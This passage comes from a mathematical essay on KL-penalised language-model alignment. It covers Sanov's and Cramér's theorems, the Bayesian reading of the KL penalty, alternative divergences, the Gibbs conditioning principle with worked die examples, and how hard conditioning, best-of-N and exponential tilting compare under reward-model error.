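A KL budget therefore caps the average error only if the error has a light right tail under the base model. Otherwise the bound is infinite for every $t$. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, identify this dependence on exponential averages as the reason standard KL arguments fail for heavy-tailed rewards.

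### Does KL measure harm or lost capability?

A policy is the distribution of a single output, but Sanov's theorem relates its KL divergence from the base model to the probability that a large batch of base-model outputs resembles the policy. If the divergence is 0.531 nats, each further draw multiplies this probability by about $e^{-0.531}\approx0.59$, to leading exponential order.

Even this interpretation requires an enormous batch. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and outputs 100 tokens long, $K$ is about $10^{470}$, so the factor $(n+1)^K$ outweighs the exponential for any feasible $n$. Sanov's theorem also holds for infinite sets of responses, but we can't tell from the limit how large a batch must be. A practical comparison would have to group responses into a few classes and compare class frequencies. Grouping never increases the KL divergence, so a base-model batch can match the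 policy's class frequencies more easily than the full divergence suggests.

The proof also does not use the content of the responses, so a policy's KL divergence from the base model does not measure how much harm it does. If a harmful response and a harmless one have equal base probability, moving the same amount of probability to either gives the same divergence. A policy that always uses the same one of ten equally common greetings has a divergence of 2.3 nats and may do no harm. A limit on the divergence does limit the harm, though. If one base-model output in a thousand is dangerous, then by the Donsker–Varadhan bound, a policy with a divergence of at most 0.5 nats can raise that rate to at most 12.7%, and a policy that changes only this rate attains the maximum.

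In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether KL divergence tracks lost capability. They fine-tuned models on a new task by supervised learning and by reinforcement learning, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. They measured the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned models on prompts from the new task. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 96% of the variance in forgetting for a small image classifier and 71% for language models. In the image task, they also worked out which correct labels would keep the model closest to the base model. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

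This is good evidence that distributional change predicts forgetting, but their fitted law uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, which runs in the opposite direction from the usual penalty. This divergence is large when the fine-tuned model stops producing outputs that the base model often produced, which is a natural sign of forgetting. Sanov's theorem gives no reason to expect the relationship.

Arguments based only on the direction of the KL divergence can also mislead. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) treats supervised learning as minimising forward KL to the optimal policy, and reinforcement learning as minimising reverse KL. Supervised learning forgot more in the experiments, even though reverse KL tends to concentrate a model on a few kinds of output, which would suggest that reinforcement learning forgets more. In simulations with normal distributions, reinforcement learning could forget more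 when the initial policy had a single peak, but it was more robust when the policy had several.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, justify the penalty without a limit of many draws. Shift the reward so that its maximum is zero, and imagine a judge who approves a response with probability $e^{\beta U(y)}$. By Bayes' rule, a base-model response that receives approval has distribution

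$$P(y\mid\text{approved})=\frac{\pi_0(y)e^{\beta U(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta U}]}=\pi_\beta(y).$$

This statement is exact for a single output. On the four-response prompt at $\beta=1$, the judge always approves D and approves C and A with probabilities 0.37 and 0.05. The judge approves about one in six base-model draws, and 29% of the approved responses are D, the same share as under the tilted policy.

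The penalty then comes from approximating this posterior. The probability of approval is $e^{\Lambda(\beta)}$, so by the Donsker–Varadhan formula, $\beta$ times the penalised objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of approval. Maximising this bound brings the policy as close as possible to the posterior, a method statisticians call variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same equivalence for an agent's whole trajectory and notes that it was already known in work that treats control as inference.

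The penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ helps define the target, while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\beta)$ measures how far the model $\pi$ is from that target during training. Swapping the arguments of the second divergence leaves the target unchanged. Korbak and colleagues point to a method that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\|\pi)$ and obtains comparable results, although it is no longer reinforcement learning. They also note that maximising reward with no penalty moves all probability to the highest-scoring outputs, which would be undesirable even with a perfect reward. They conclude that KL-penalised training succeeds because it approximates a target distribution, not because it maximises reward.

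The Bayesian account is more convincing when the reward is a log-probability. If $U(y)$ is the log-probability that $y$ is inoffensive, the tilt at $\beta=1$ is the base model conditioned on inoffensive text. A typical reward model's score is not a log-probability of this kind, so we have to choose how strong the evidence should be by setting $\beta$. The evidence may also be wrong, because $U$ includes the reward model's error.

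Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why mean reward rises roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)}$ during training. The Gaussian rate function may explain this. If base-model rewards are normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the tilted policy's mean reward is $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\|\pi_0)}$.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which also adopts the Bayesian interpretation, notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL divergence. It also reports a finding that the penalty increases proxy reward at a given divergence but doesn't increase true reward.

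### Other divergences

The exponential form of the tilt depends on the choice of penalty. Zhang and colleagues define an $f$-divergence as the base model's average of $f(\pi/\pi_0)$, where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. If such a divergence replaces KL in the penalised objective, the optimal ratio $w(y)=\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ solves

$$f'(w(y))=\beta\,(U(y)-c)$$

wherever it is positive, with the constant $c$ chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. For $f(w)=w\log w$, which gives $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$, the solution is the exponential tilt. For $f(w)=-\log w$, which gives $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, the weight is proportional to $1/(c-U)$, with $c$ above the highest reward. The chi-squared divergence, $f(w)=(w-1)^2$, makes the weight linear in reward. Rényi divergences, which Zhang and colleagues propose for heavy-tailed rewards, lead to other policies again.

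The table compares these penalties on the four-response prompt, with each penalty's strength set so that the mean proxy reward is 1.763. The last column assumes that response D is the fabrication and has a true value of zero.

| Penalty | Weight on base probability | A | B | C | D | Mean V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π₀) | exponential in U | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 0.88 |
| KL(π₀‖π) | proportional to 1/(c − U) | 0.222 | 0.195 | 0.180 | 0.403 | 0.56 |
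| Chi-squared | linear in U | 0.017 | 0.397 | 0.391 | 0.195 | 1.18 |

All three policies have the same proxy reward, but their exposure to an error at the top of the scale differs by a factor of two. The forward-KL policy has a lower mean true value than the base model's 0.60. If D is in fact good, the three policies are equally valuable on average. The chi-squared policy almost eliminates A, which would matter if A had merit that the reward doesn't measure.

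Experiments have not settled whether forward or reverse KL trains better. In *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), a three-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions with a search engine averaged 42.3% accuracy with forward KL and 36.4% with reverse KL. Adding a regulariser raised the reverse KL accuracy to 42.5%. This experiment measured divergence from a moving average of the model being trained, so its optimum was not a tilt of the original base model. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for mathematical reasoning, and explained that forward KL probably keeps the outputs more random than is useful.

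The direction in a paper's formula may not even be the one that its code applies. A popular estimate of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ averages $r-1-\log r$ over the policy's samples, where $r=\pi_0/\pi$. Its average value is correct. But if a programmer differentiates the estimate while holding the samples fixed, the average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[(1-r)\nabla\log\pi]=-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\nabla\log\pi]=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi).$$

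*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes this reversal as incidental and warns that it behaves poorly when the divergence is large. A training run with this flaw moves towards the policy in the second row of the table, even though the exponential tilt is the optimum of its stated objective.

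## What do samples look like when their average reward is extreme?

Cramér's theorem gives the probability that a batch of base-model outputs has a high average reward. The Gibbs conditioning principle describes the batches in which this happens. Draw $n$ outputs $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ independently from the base model $\pi_0$, and keep the batch only if its average reward $S_n/n$ is at least $u$, where $u$ exceeds the base model's mean reward $\mu$. Let $\pi_\beta$ be the reward-tilted policy whose mean reward is exactly $u$. Then, for any fixed number $k$ of the draws,

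$$P_{\pi_0}\!\left(Y_1=y_1,\dots,Y_k=y_k\;\middle|\;\frac{S_n}{n}\ge u\right)\longrightarrow\prod_{i=1}^{k}\pi_\beta(y_i)\qquad(n\to\infty).$$

With $k=1$, this means any one output in a surviving batch follows the tilted policy in the limit. With larger $k$, the $k$ outputs are also independent in the limit, even though the condition applies to the batch as a whole.

The draws must be independent and come from the same distribution, $k$ and $u$ must stay fixed as $n$ grows, and some tilted policy must have mean reward $u$. If the set of responses is finite, such a policy exists for every $u$ strictly between $\mu$ and the highest reward. If $u$ is below $\mu$, the condition has no effect in the limit, because nearly every batch satisfies it.

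### A die with an average of 4.5

Let the base model be a fair die and the reward the number it shows, so $\mu=3.5$. The tilted law gives face $j$ a probability proportional to $e^{\beta j}$, and its mean is 4.5 when $\beta\approx0.371$. Each face is then about 1.449 times as probable as the next lower face. The KL divergence of this law from the fair die is 0.178 nats, which is also Cramér's exponent $I(4.5)$.

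The table compares the tilted law with the exact conditional probabilities of a single roll, to three decimals.

| Law of one roll | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted, β = 0.371 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 4.50 |
| Average exactly 4.5, n = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 4.50 |
| Average exactly 4.5, n = 10 | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.119 | 0.176 | 0.247 | 0.334 | 4.50 |
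| Average exactly 4.5, n = 100 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.166 | 0.241 | 0.346 | 4.50 |
| Average at least 4.5, n = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 5.00 |
| Average at least 4.5, n = 10 | 0.036 | 0.064 | 0.106 | 0.167 | 0.255 | 0.372 | 4.66 |
| Average at least 4.5, n = 100 | 0.052 | 0.077 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.242 | 0.351 | 4.52 |

The exact figures come from counting. Ten rolls can total 45 in 831,204 ways. In 277,464 of these, the first roll is a six and the other nine total 39. The probability that the first roll is a six, given a total of 45, is therefore 277,464/831,204, or about 0.334.

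With two rolls, the tilted law is a poor approximation, since a one or a two makes the required average impossible. With ten rolls, no probability is off by more than 0.025. The rows for "at least 4.5" converge more slowly because the sequences that meet this condition tend to overshoot it. Near the threshold, each total is about 0.69 times as likely as the total one point lower, so the expected excess stays near two points however long the sequence is. The excess per roll therefore shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

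Sequences that average at least 4.5 become very rare as the number of rolls $n$ grows. They make up about 3.9% of all sequences at $n=10$, but only about 1.5 in a billion at $n=100$.

### From gas molecules to samples

The question began in physics, as the problem of finding the energy distribution of one particle when a large number of particles share a fixed total energy. Darwin and Fowler worked out a method for this in 1922, according to the history in *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability* (Van Campenhout and Cover, 1981). In probability theory, Vasicek proved in *A Conditional Law of Large Numbers* (1980) that the frequencies in a sample with prescribed averages converge to the maximum-entropy distribution with those averages.

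Van Campenhout and Cover turned from the frequencies to the law of a single draw. Their first theorem is the die example for a die with any number of sides and an exact average, and the proof takes two steps. For any law $q$ on the faces,

$$P_q(Y_1=j\mid S_n=nu)=q(j)\,\frac{P_q(S_{n-1}=nu-j)}{P_q(S_n=nu)}.$$

If $u$ is the mean of $q$, the fraction tends to 1 for every $j$, because totals close to the expected one are almost equally likely. So requiring the expected average has no effect in the limit. Tilting does not change the conditional law, because it multiplies the probability of every sequence with total $nu$ by the same factor, $e^{\beta nu-n\Lambda(\beta)}$, which cancels. We can therefore tilt the die until its mean is $u$ and apply the argument above to the tilted die.

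Conditioning on an exact average requires some care. Van Campenhout and Cover give the example of a variable that takes the values 0, π and 5. If $n$ draws total exactly $n\pi$, every draw must equal π, whatever the original probabilities were. Reward-model scores are arbitrary decimals, so conditioning on their exact average could similarly isolate a few peculiar batches. Conditioning on a threshold or an interval of averages avoids this problem. Van Campenhout and Cover present a 1973 theorem of Lanford's for the interval case.

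In *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (1984), Csiszár generalised the result to conditions that require the batch's empirical distribution to lie in a given convex set, such as a minimum average reward. Csiszár, Cover and Choi point out in *Conditional Limit Theorems under Markov Conditioning* (1987) that the theorem also covers sets in which no distribution attains the smallest KL divergence from the original one.

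### The Pythagorean inequality

Csiszár's argument relies on a geometric property of KL divergence. Let $C$ be a convex set of distributions on a finite set of responses, and let $q^*$ be the member of $C$ with the smallest divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q^*\|\pi_0)$. Csiszár's name for $q^*$ is the I-projection of $\pi_0$ on $C$. Every $q$ in $C$ then satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi_0)\ge \mathrm{KL}(q\|q^*)+\mathrm{KL}(q^*\|\pi_0).$$

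Squared distances behave the same way when we project a point onto a convex region, because the angle at the projection is at least a right angle.

To prove the inequality, move from $q^*$ towards $q$ along the line $q_t=(1-t)q^*+tq$. These mixtures all lie in $C$, so their divergence from $\pi_0$ is smallest at $t=0$ and its slope there cannot be negative. Differentiating gives

$$\sum_y\big(q(y)-q^*(y)\big)\log\frac{q^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\ge0,$$

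which means that the average of $\log(q^*/\pi_0)$ under $q$ is at least $\mathrm{KL}(q^*\|\pi_0)$. Adding $\mathrm{KL}(q\|q^*)$ to both sides gives the result. (If $q^*$ gave zero probability to a response that $q$ can produce, the slope would be $-\infty$, which is impossible at a minimum.)

When $C$ is the set of distributions with mean reward at least $u$, the I-projection is the tilted policy $\pi_\beta$, as shown in the discussion of Sanov's theorem.

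### The proof

Apply the inequality to whole batches. Let $A_n$ be the event that the average reward is at least $u$, and let $P_n$ be the joint law of the $n$ draws given $A_n$. Conditioning on an event costs minus the logarithm of its probability, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_n\|\pi_0^{n})=-\log P_{\pi_0}(A_n),$$

where $\pi_0^{n}$ is the law of $n$ independent base-model draws.

Now measure the same divergence by way of $n$ independent draws from the tilted policy. The log-ratio of $\pi_\beta^{n}$ to $\pi_0^{n}$ is $\beta S_n-n\Lambda(\beta)$. Every surviving batch has $S_n\ge nu$, so this log-ratio is at least $n[\beta u-\Lambda(\beta)]=nI(u)$. Therefore

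$$\mathrm{KL}(P_n\|\pi_\beta^{n})\le-\log P_{\pi_0}(A_n)-nI(u).$$

By Cramér's theorem, the difference between the two terms on the right grows more slowly than $n$. The Bahadur–Rao refinement shows that it grows like $\tfrac12\log n$.

It remains to get from the whole batch to a few of its members. For a joint law $P$ of two blocks, with marginal laws $P_1$ and $P_2$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q_1\otimes Q_2)=\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_1\otimes P_2)+\mathrm{KL}(P_1\|Q_1)+\mathrm{KL}(P_2\|Q_2),$$

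where $\otimes$ joins two laws independently. The first term on the right measures the dependence between the blocks and is never negative. Cut the batch into $\lfloor n/k\rfloor$ blocks of $k$ draws. By symmetry every block has the same law $P_{n,k}$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{n,k}\|\pi_\beta^{k})\le\frac{-\log P_{\pi_0}(A_n)-nI(u)}{\lfloor n/k\rfloor}.$$

For fixed $k$ the right side tends to zero. By Pinsker's inequality, the difference in the probability of any event is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so it also tends to zero, which completes the proof. Cattiaux and Gozlan (2002), *Deviations Lower Bounds and Conditional Principles*, give a more general version of this block bound and use it for averages confined to a window around $u$ that narrows as $n$ grows. The principle still holds if the window doesn't narrow too fast.

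The bound can be very loose. For ten rolls of the die, the numerator is $3.244-1.782=1.462$ nats. Dividing by ten gives an upper bound of 0.146 nats on the divergence between a single roll's distribution and the tilted law, but the actual divergence is 0.0066 nats.

### Why the draws are nearly independent

The condition makes the draws dependent. If ten rolls must total 45, a six on one roll leaves less for the other nine, but the reduction is spread across all nine. For an exact total, the correlation between any two draws is $-1/(n-1)$, which is $-0.11$ for ten rolls and $-0.01$ for a hundred.

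In their proof, Csiszár and colleagues count types, as in the proof of Sanov's theorem. Given the frequencies in the batch, every ordering is equally likely, so looking at $k$ samples from the batch is like drawing $k$ balls without replacement from an urn of $n$. The urn's composition is close to $\pi_\beta$ with high probability. If $k$ is small compared with $n$, it makes little difference whether we return each ball before drawing the next.

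The block bound, roughly $k(\log n)/(2n)$, tends to zero if $k$ grows more slowly than $n/\log n$. *Refinements of the Gibbs conditioning principle* (Dembo and Zeitouni, 1996) extends the principle to any $k$ that grows more slowly than $n$. The principle fails when $k$ is a fixed fraction of $n$. If the total reward is fixed exactly, the summed reward of $k$ draws has only $(n-k)/(n-1)$ of the variance it would have if the draws were independent. For half of a large batch, this ratio is about one half, so the distribution of the sum is enough to distinguish the draws from independent ones.

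### Where the principle fails

Csiszár and colleagues require a unique closest distribution. Without one, samples can stay dependent even as $n$ grows. Suppose we keep sequences of die rolls whose average is at least 4.5 or at most 2.5. The two tilted laws are mirror images and equally close to the fair die, so a surviving sequence follows one or the other, each with probability one half. A single roll is a six with probability 0.201, the average over the two cases. Two given rolls are both sixes with probability 0.062, compared with 0.040 if they were independent. The dependence persists because each roll is evidence of which kind of sequence it came from. Requiring only that the average reward be at least some threshold cannot cause this, because the distributions that meet the requirement form a convex set, which has only one closest distribution.

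The conditioning principle also requires the tilted law to exist. It does not exist in Van Campenhout and Cover's example of the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. However large the required average, the law of any one draw tends to the original distribution as the sample grows. A few draws can supply the excess, and they are too small a share of the sample to affect the law of a typical draw.

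With very light tails, by contrast, all the draws concentrate around the required average when that average increases without limit as $n$ grows, so each contributes about equally. Broniatowski and Cao (2013) cite this earlier result of theirs in *Light tails* and show that, under further regularity conditions, a tilted law still approximates the distribution of one draw.

### Outputs in a batch

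The principle applies to a language model in two ways, depending on what counts as a draw. In the batch reading, each draw is a complete output, and $n$ is the number of outputs sampled for one prompt. If we keep only batches with a high average reward, the distribution of an output picked at random from a kept batch approaches the reward-tilted policy as $n$ grows.

This reading allows tokens within an output to depend on one another in any way, and the reward may be any function of the finished text. The outputs must be independent of one another, so the model must not see its earlier attempts before writing the next one. The selection must also act on the batch average. Applying a threshold to each output separately is hard conditioning, which generally leads to a different distribution.

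Batch selection reaches the optimum of KL-penalised training only in the limit, but it never has to compute an exponential weight.

For the prompt with four responses, if we keep only batches with an average reward of at least 1.763, the responses in a large kept batch approximately follow the tilt at $\beta=1$. If the top-scoring response D is the fabrication, nearly three in ten responses in such a batch are fabrications, even though no single response had to score highly.

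Because the selection depends only on the rewards, the proportions of good and bad responses among selected responses with a given reward are the same in expectation as among base-model responses with that reward, for every $n$. As with the pass-or-fail checker, the share of errors rises only if selection shifts responses toward rewards at which errors are more common.

When a batch mixes prompts, the result depends on how the prompts are chosen. If each draw picks a prompt at random and then a response, the principle tilts the joint distribution of prompts and responses, so surviving batches over-represent prompts on which the base model tends to score well. Training cannot produce this shift because it changes only the responses. If the list of prompts is fixed in advance, an extension of the proof shows that nearly every response follows the tilted distribution for its own prompt, with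 the same $\beta$ for all prompts. Training with the same penalty on every prompt also has this optimum.

### Tokens within an output

In the token reading, the draws are the $m$ tokens of a single output, and the condition is that the output's reward per token is high. The theorem applies directly if the tokens are independent with the same distribution and the reward is a sum of separate token scores. If the output is also long and the required total reward grows in proportion to its length, a token at any given position follows a tilted distribution over the vocabulary.

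Real tokens depend on the tokens before them. Csiszár and colleagues capture some of this dependence with a Markov chain, in which each token depends only on the one before, and let the score depend on neighbouring pairs. Given a high average score, tokens far from both ends behave like a new Markov chain in the limit of long sequences. This chain has the smallest KL divergence per token from the original among all chains that meet the score requirement.

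Even independent tokens become dependent under such a condition. For example, if we keep a long string of fair coin flips only when at least two thirds of its neighbouring pairs are two heads, a flip in the middle of a surviving string is heads with probability 0.8. That probability is 5/6 after a head and 2/3 after a tail. The first flip is heads with probability only 2/3, because it belongs to just one pair. Csiszár and colleagues found this exception surprising, since it disappears if the last token counts as a neighbour of the first. The batch reading has no such exception because a batch has no order.

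Csiszár and colleagues extend their theorem to chains with any fixed length of memory, and *I-Projection and Conditional Limit-Theorems for Discrete Parameter Markov-Processes* (Schroeder, 1993) treats Markov processes on more general spaces. A language model with a limited context window is formally a chain with fixed memory. With a window of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, however, the chain has about $10^{4699}$ possible states. A single output visits almost none of them, so a limit that relies on the chain revisiting its states is of little use for describing that output.

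The reward poses a separate difficulty because it can't be written as a sum of a fixed function over short runs of tokens. A reward model scores the finished response, and one wrong number at the end of a calculation can lower the score for everything before it.

Under weaker assumptions, a conditioned law and a tilted law can still agree about averages over a long output. *Asymptotic equivalence of probability measures and stochastic processes* (Touchette, 2018) compares two laws for a whole sequence through their log-ratio divided by the length. If this quantity tends to zero and certain large-deviation principles hold, then averages such as the share of tokens of some type settle on the same typical values under both laws. The result does not give the probability of any particular token or of the output as a whole.

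## When do conditioning on reward and tilting by reward agree?

For a single output, hard conditioning and tilting give different distributions even when their mean rewards match. They agree on the typical features of a large batch or a long output if the rate function has the right shape. Even then, the KL divergence between them can keep growing.

### One draw with an exponential reward

Suppose that base-model rewards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so $P_{\pi_0}(U>x)=e^{-x}$, and we want a mean reward of 10.

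Hard conditioning keeps only outputs with $U\ge t$. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so the excess over $t$ again has mean 1, and the kept outputs have mean $t+1$. A mean of 10 therefore requires $t=9$. One output in $e^9\approx8{,}100$ passes, and the KL divergence is $-\log e^{-9}=9$ nats.

The tilt with mean 10 has $\beta=1-1/10=0.9$. The tilted reward is again exponential, now with mean 10, and the divergence is $10-1-\ln10\approx6.70$ nats.

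For best-of-N, the expected maximum of $N$ unit exponentials is $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N$, which first reaches 10 at $N=12{,}367$. The divergence is $\log N-(N-1)/N\approx8.42$ nats.

| Policy with mean reward 10 | KL from base (nats) | Standard deviation of U | Share with U between 9 and 12 | Share with U above 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard conditioning, U ≥ 9 | 9.00 | 1.0 | 95% | 8 in 10 billion |
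| Tilt, β = 0.9 | 6.70 | 10.0 | 11% | 5% |
| Best-of-12,367 | 8.42 | 1.3 | 71% | 1 in a billion |

*The Reweighting Principle in Statistical Mechanics* (Romano, 2026) splits the KL divergence of any reweighted distribution from the original into two terms. The first is minus the logarithm of the original probability of the outputs that remain possible, and the second measures how much probability is redistributed among them. Only the first term is nonzero for hard conditioning, and only the second for tilting. Each time we halve the width of a thin band of allowed rewards, the divergence rises by about $\ln2\approx0.69$ nats, and conditioning on an exact value of a continuous reward makes it infinite.

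The tilt has the lowest KL divergence from the base model because it still gives probability to ordinary outputs. About 59% of its outputs score below 9, and a few very high scores raise the mean. Hard conditioning can multiply an output's probability by at most $e^9$, and best-of-N by at most $N$. The tilt multiplies it by $e^{0.9U}/10$, which grows without limit as the score $U$ increases.

All three policies reweight by reward alone, so, as with batch selection, their true values can differ only because they distribute probability differently over reward levels. Suppose the proxy is accurate up to 30 and every output that scores higher is worthless. The tilt's mean true value is then about 8.0, while the other two stay almost exactly at 10. If the worthless outputs instead score between 9 and 12, the tilt is by far the safest of the three. So a policy with lower KL divergence at the same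 proxy reward is not necessarily less exposed to reward-model error.

### Exact agreement on a single draw

Conditioning on a reward threshold can reproduce a tilt exactly if the threshold is random. In the Bayesian reading, the judge approves an output with probability $e^{\beta(U-b)}$, where $b$ is the highest reward. The judge could instead draw a new threshold $b-E/\beta$ for each output, where $E$ is exponential with mean 1, and approve the output if $U$ is at least that threshold. This happens when $E\ge\beta(b-U)$, which has probability $e^{\beta(U-b)}$.

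This works only if the reward has a maximum. Conditioning on an event of probability $p$ never multiplies an output's probability by more than $1/p$, so no such event can produce the tilt in the exponential example.

A noisy observation can also produce a tilt. Represent each response by a vector $\phi(y)$, with all the vectors the same length, and suppose we observe the vector of an unknown response plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. If the observation is $z$, Bayes' rule gives

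$$P(y\mid z)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{-\|z-\phi(y)\|^2/2\sigma^2}\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{z\cdot\phi(y)/\sigma^2},$$

because the squared lengths are the same for every $y$ and cancel. This is exactly a tilt, whose reward is the component of $\phi(y)$ in the direction of $z$ and whose strength is $\|z\|/\sigma^2$. If we instead add Gaussian noise to the scalar reward, a term $-U^2/2\sigma^2$ remains in the exponent and holds back the highest scores.

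For best-of-N, Balasundaram and Rameshwar identify every reward distribution that gives exact agreement, assuming that draws never tie. Let $F(u)$ be the base model's probability of a reward of at most $u$. Best-of-N multiplies the base probability of an output by $N F(U)^{N-1}$, while the tilt multiplies it by $e^{\beta U}/Z_\beta$. The two factors agree only if $F$ is itself exponential up to a highest reward $b$:

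$$F(u)=e^{\beta(u-b)/(N-1)}\quad\text{for }u\le b.$$

So the shortfall $b-U$ must be exponential with mean $(N-1)/\beta$. If the mean shortfall is 1, best-of-N is exactly the tilt with $\beta=N-1$, for every $N$. This reward distribution is the mirror image of the one in the table, with an upper limit at $b$ and a long tail of low rewards.

A finite vocabulary breaks the exact equality, but possibly only slightly. For $d$ equally likely words with rewards on the matching logarithmic scale, Balasundaram and Rameshwar find a divergence between the two policies of

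$$\frac{N}{8(N-2)}\,\frac1{d^2}$$

to leading order, for $N\ge4$. With 1,000 words and $N=10$ this is about $1.6\times10^{-7}$ nats. The match depends on the special reward and the uniform base distribution, and real next-word probabilities are far from uniform.

Yang and colleagues earlier reported that best-of-$N$ and the tilt were close for randomly generated base distributions and rewards. The divergence of best-of-$N$ from the tilt was at most 0.01 nats for every $N$ up to 1,000 when there were more than 1,000 possible outcomes, and it stayed below 0.5 nats when there were fewer than ten. The four-response prompt fits these results, since best-of-4 is about 0.08 nats from the nearest tilt.

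But this closeness cannot hold for every reward distribution. With the exponential reward, best-of-100 is at least 1.07 nats from every tilt, and a large vocabulary with roughly exponential scores would behave nearly the same way. The experiments are therefore evidence about the random rewards that Yang and colleagues generated, but weaker evidence about reward models in general.

### Conditioning a batch

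Conditioning on a batch's average reward brings the divergence from the base model, per output, down towards that of the tilt. In the exponential example, we draw $n$ outputs and keep the batch if its average reward passes a threshold, chosen so that kept batches have a mean reward of exactly 10. The divergence of the kept batches from $n$ independent tilted draws is then their divergence from $n$ independent base draws minus $nI(10)$.

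| $n$ | Threshold | Cost per output (nats) | Whole batch's KL from the tilt | The same, per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.000 | 9.00 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 9.890 | 7.03 | 3.29 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 9.989 | 6.74 | 4.42 | 0.044 |

As $n$ grows, the conditioned batch's divergence from the base model approaches the tilt's 6.70 nats per output. Its divergence from the tilt shrinks towards zero per output, but grows for the whole batch by roughly $\frac12\ln10\approx1.15$ nats for each tenfold increase in $n$.

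### Equivalence of ensembles

Statistical physicists have long studied this comparison, which they call "equivalence of ensembles". The microcanonical ensemble fixes a system's energy, which is hard conditioning, and the canonical ensemble fixes the temperature and lets the energy vary, which is exponential tilting. They ask whether the two ensembles give the same predictions as the number of particles grows.

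To translate this, consider a system of size $n$, such as a batch of $n$ outputs or one output of $n$ tokens, with total reward $R_n$. Let $I(u)$ be the rate function of $R_n/n$ under the base model, and let

$$\lambda(\beta)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{\beta R_n}\right].$$

The parts of the system may depend on one another, so $I$ need not be convex. Stretches of its graph can lie above a straight line joining two other points of the graph. The convex hull of $I$, written $I^{**}$, is the largest convex function that is nowhere above $I$, and it replaces each such stretch with a straight line.

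In *Equivalence and nonequivalence of ensembles*, Touchette (2015) proves that conditioning on an average near $u$ agrees with some tilt when $I(u)=I^{**}(u)$, and with none when $I(u)>I^{**}(u)$, apart from possible exceptions at the ends of the range of rewards. The physics papers state the condition for the entropy, $-I$, so they require concavity instead of convexity. Touchette compares the ensembles at three levels of detail.

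| Level | What it compares | Strictly convex at $u$ | Straight segment at $u$ | Dent at $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic | The functions $I$ and $\lambda$ | Each determines the other | Each determines the other | $\lambda$ gives only the convex hull |
| Macrostate | Typical values of large-scale features | Same values | Conditioned values are among the candidates for the tilt | No value in common, at any $\beta$ |
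| Measure | Probabilities of complete configurations | KL per unit of size tends to 0 | KL per unit tends to 0, but the log-ratio may not settle under the tilt | KL per unit stays positive for every $\beta$ |

At the thermodynamic level, $\lambda$ is always the Legendre transform of $I$, but transforming back gives $I^{**}$, the convex envelope of $I$. Where $I$ lies above $I^{**}$, it therefore can't be recovered from $\lambda$. No tilt concentrates the average reward at a value inside such a region, and the tilted average jumps across it as $\beta$ rises.

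The macrostate argument starts from an identity that holds at every $n$. All configurations with the same total reward receive the same tilting factor, so the tilted law is a mixture of conditioned laws, one for each possible average. The tilt settles on averages where

$$J_\beta(u)=I(u)-\beta u+\lambda(\beta)$$

is zero, and its typical features are those of the conditioned laws at these averages. If $J_\beta$ has a single zero, the two ensembles agree. If $u$ lies in a dent, $J_\beta(u)$ is positive for every $\beta$, and no tilt reproduces the features of the law conditioned at $u$.

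In *Large Deviation Principles and Complete Equivalence and Nonequivalence Results*, Ellis, Haven and Turkington had already proved this for a broad class of models of turbulent fluids. Earlier work had shown that agreement at the thermodynamic level is sufficient for the typical states to agree. Ellis, Haven and Turkington showed that it is also necessary, and that under a dent the two sets of typical states are disjoint.

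At the measure level, the divergence of the conditioned law from the tilted law, divided by $n$, tends to $J_\beta(u)$. Minimising this limit over $\beta$ gives $I(u)-I^{**}(u)$, the gap between $I$ and its convex envelope. Where the gap is positive, the divergence grows in proportion to $n$ even for the best choice of $\beta$. Where the gap is zero, the divergence at the best $\beta$ grows more slowly than $n$, but as Touchette points out, it need not be zero.

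The earlier density proportional to $e^{-x}/(1+x^3)$ illustrates the straight segment. It allows average rewards that no tilted policy has as its mean. If we condition a large batch on one of these averages, a typical draw follows the tilt at $\beta=1$, and a vanishing share of draws supplies the rest of the reward. The divergence per draw between the conditioned batch and the tilted policy tends to zero even though their mean rewards differ.

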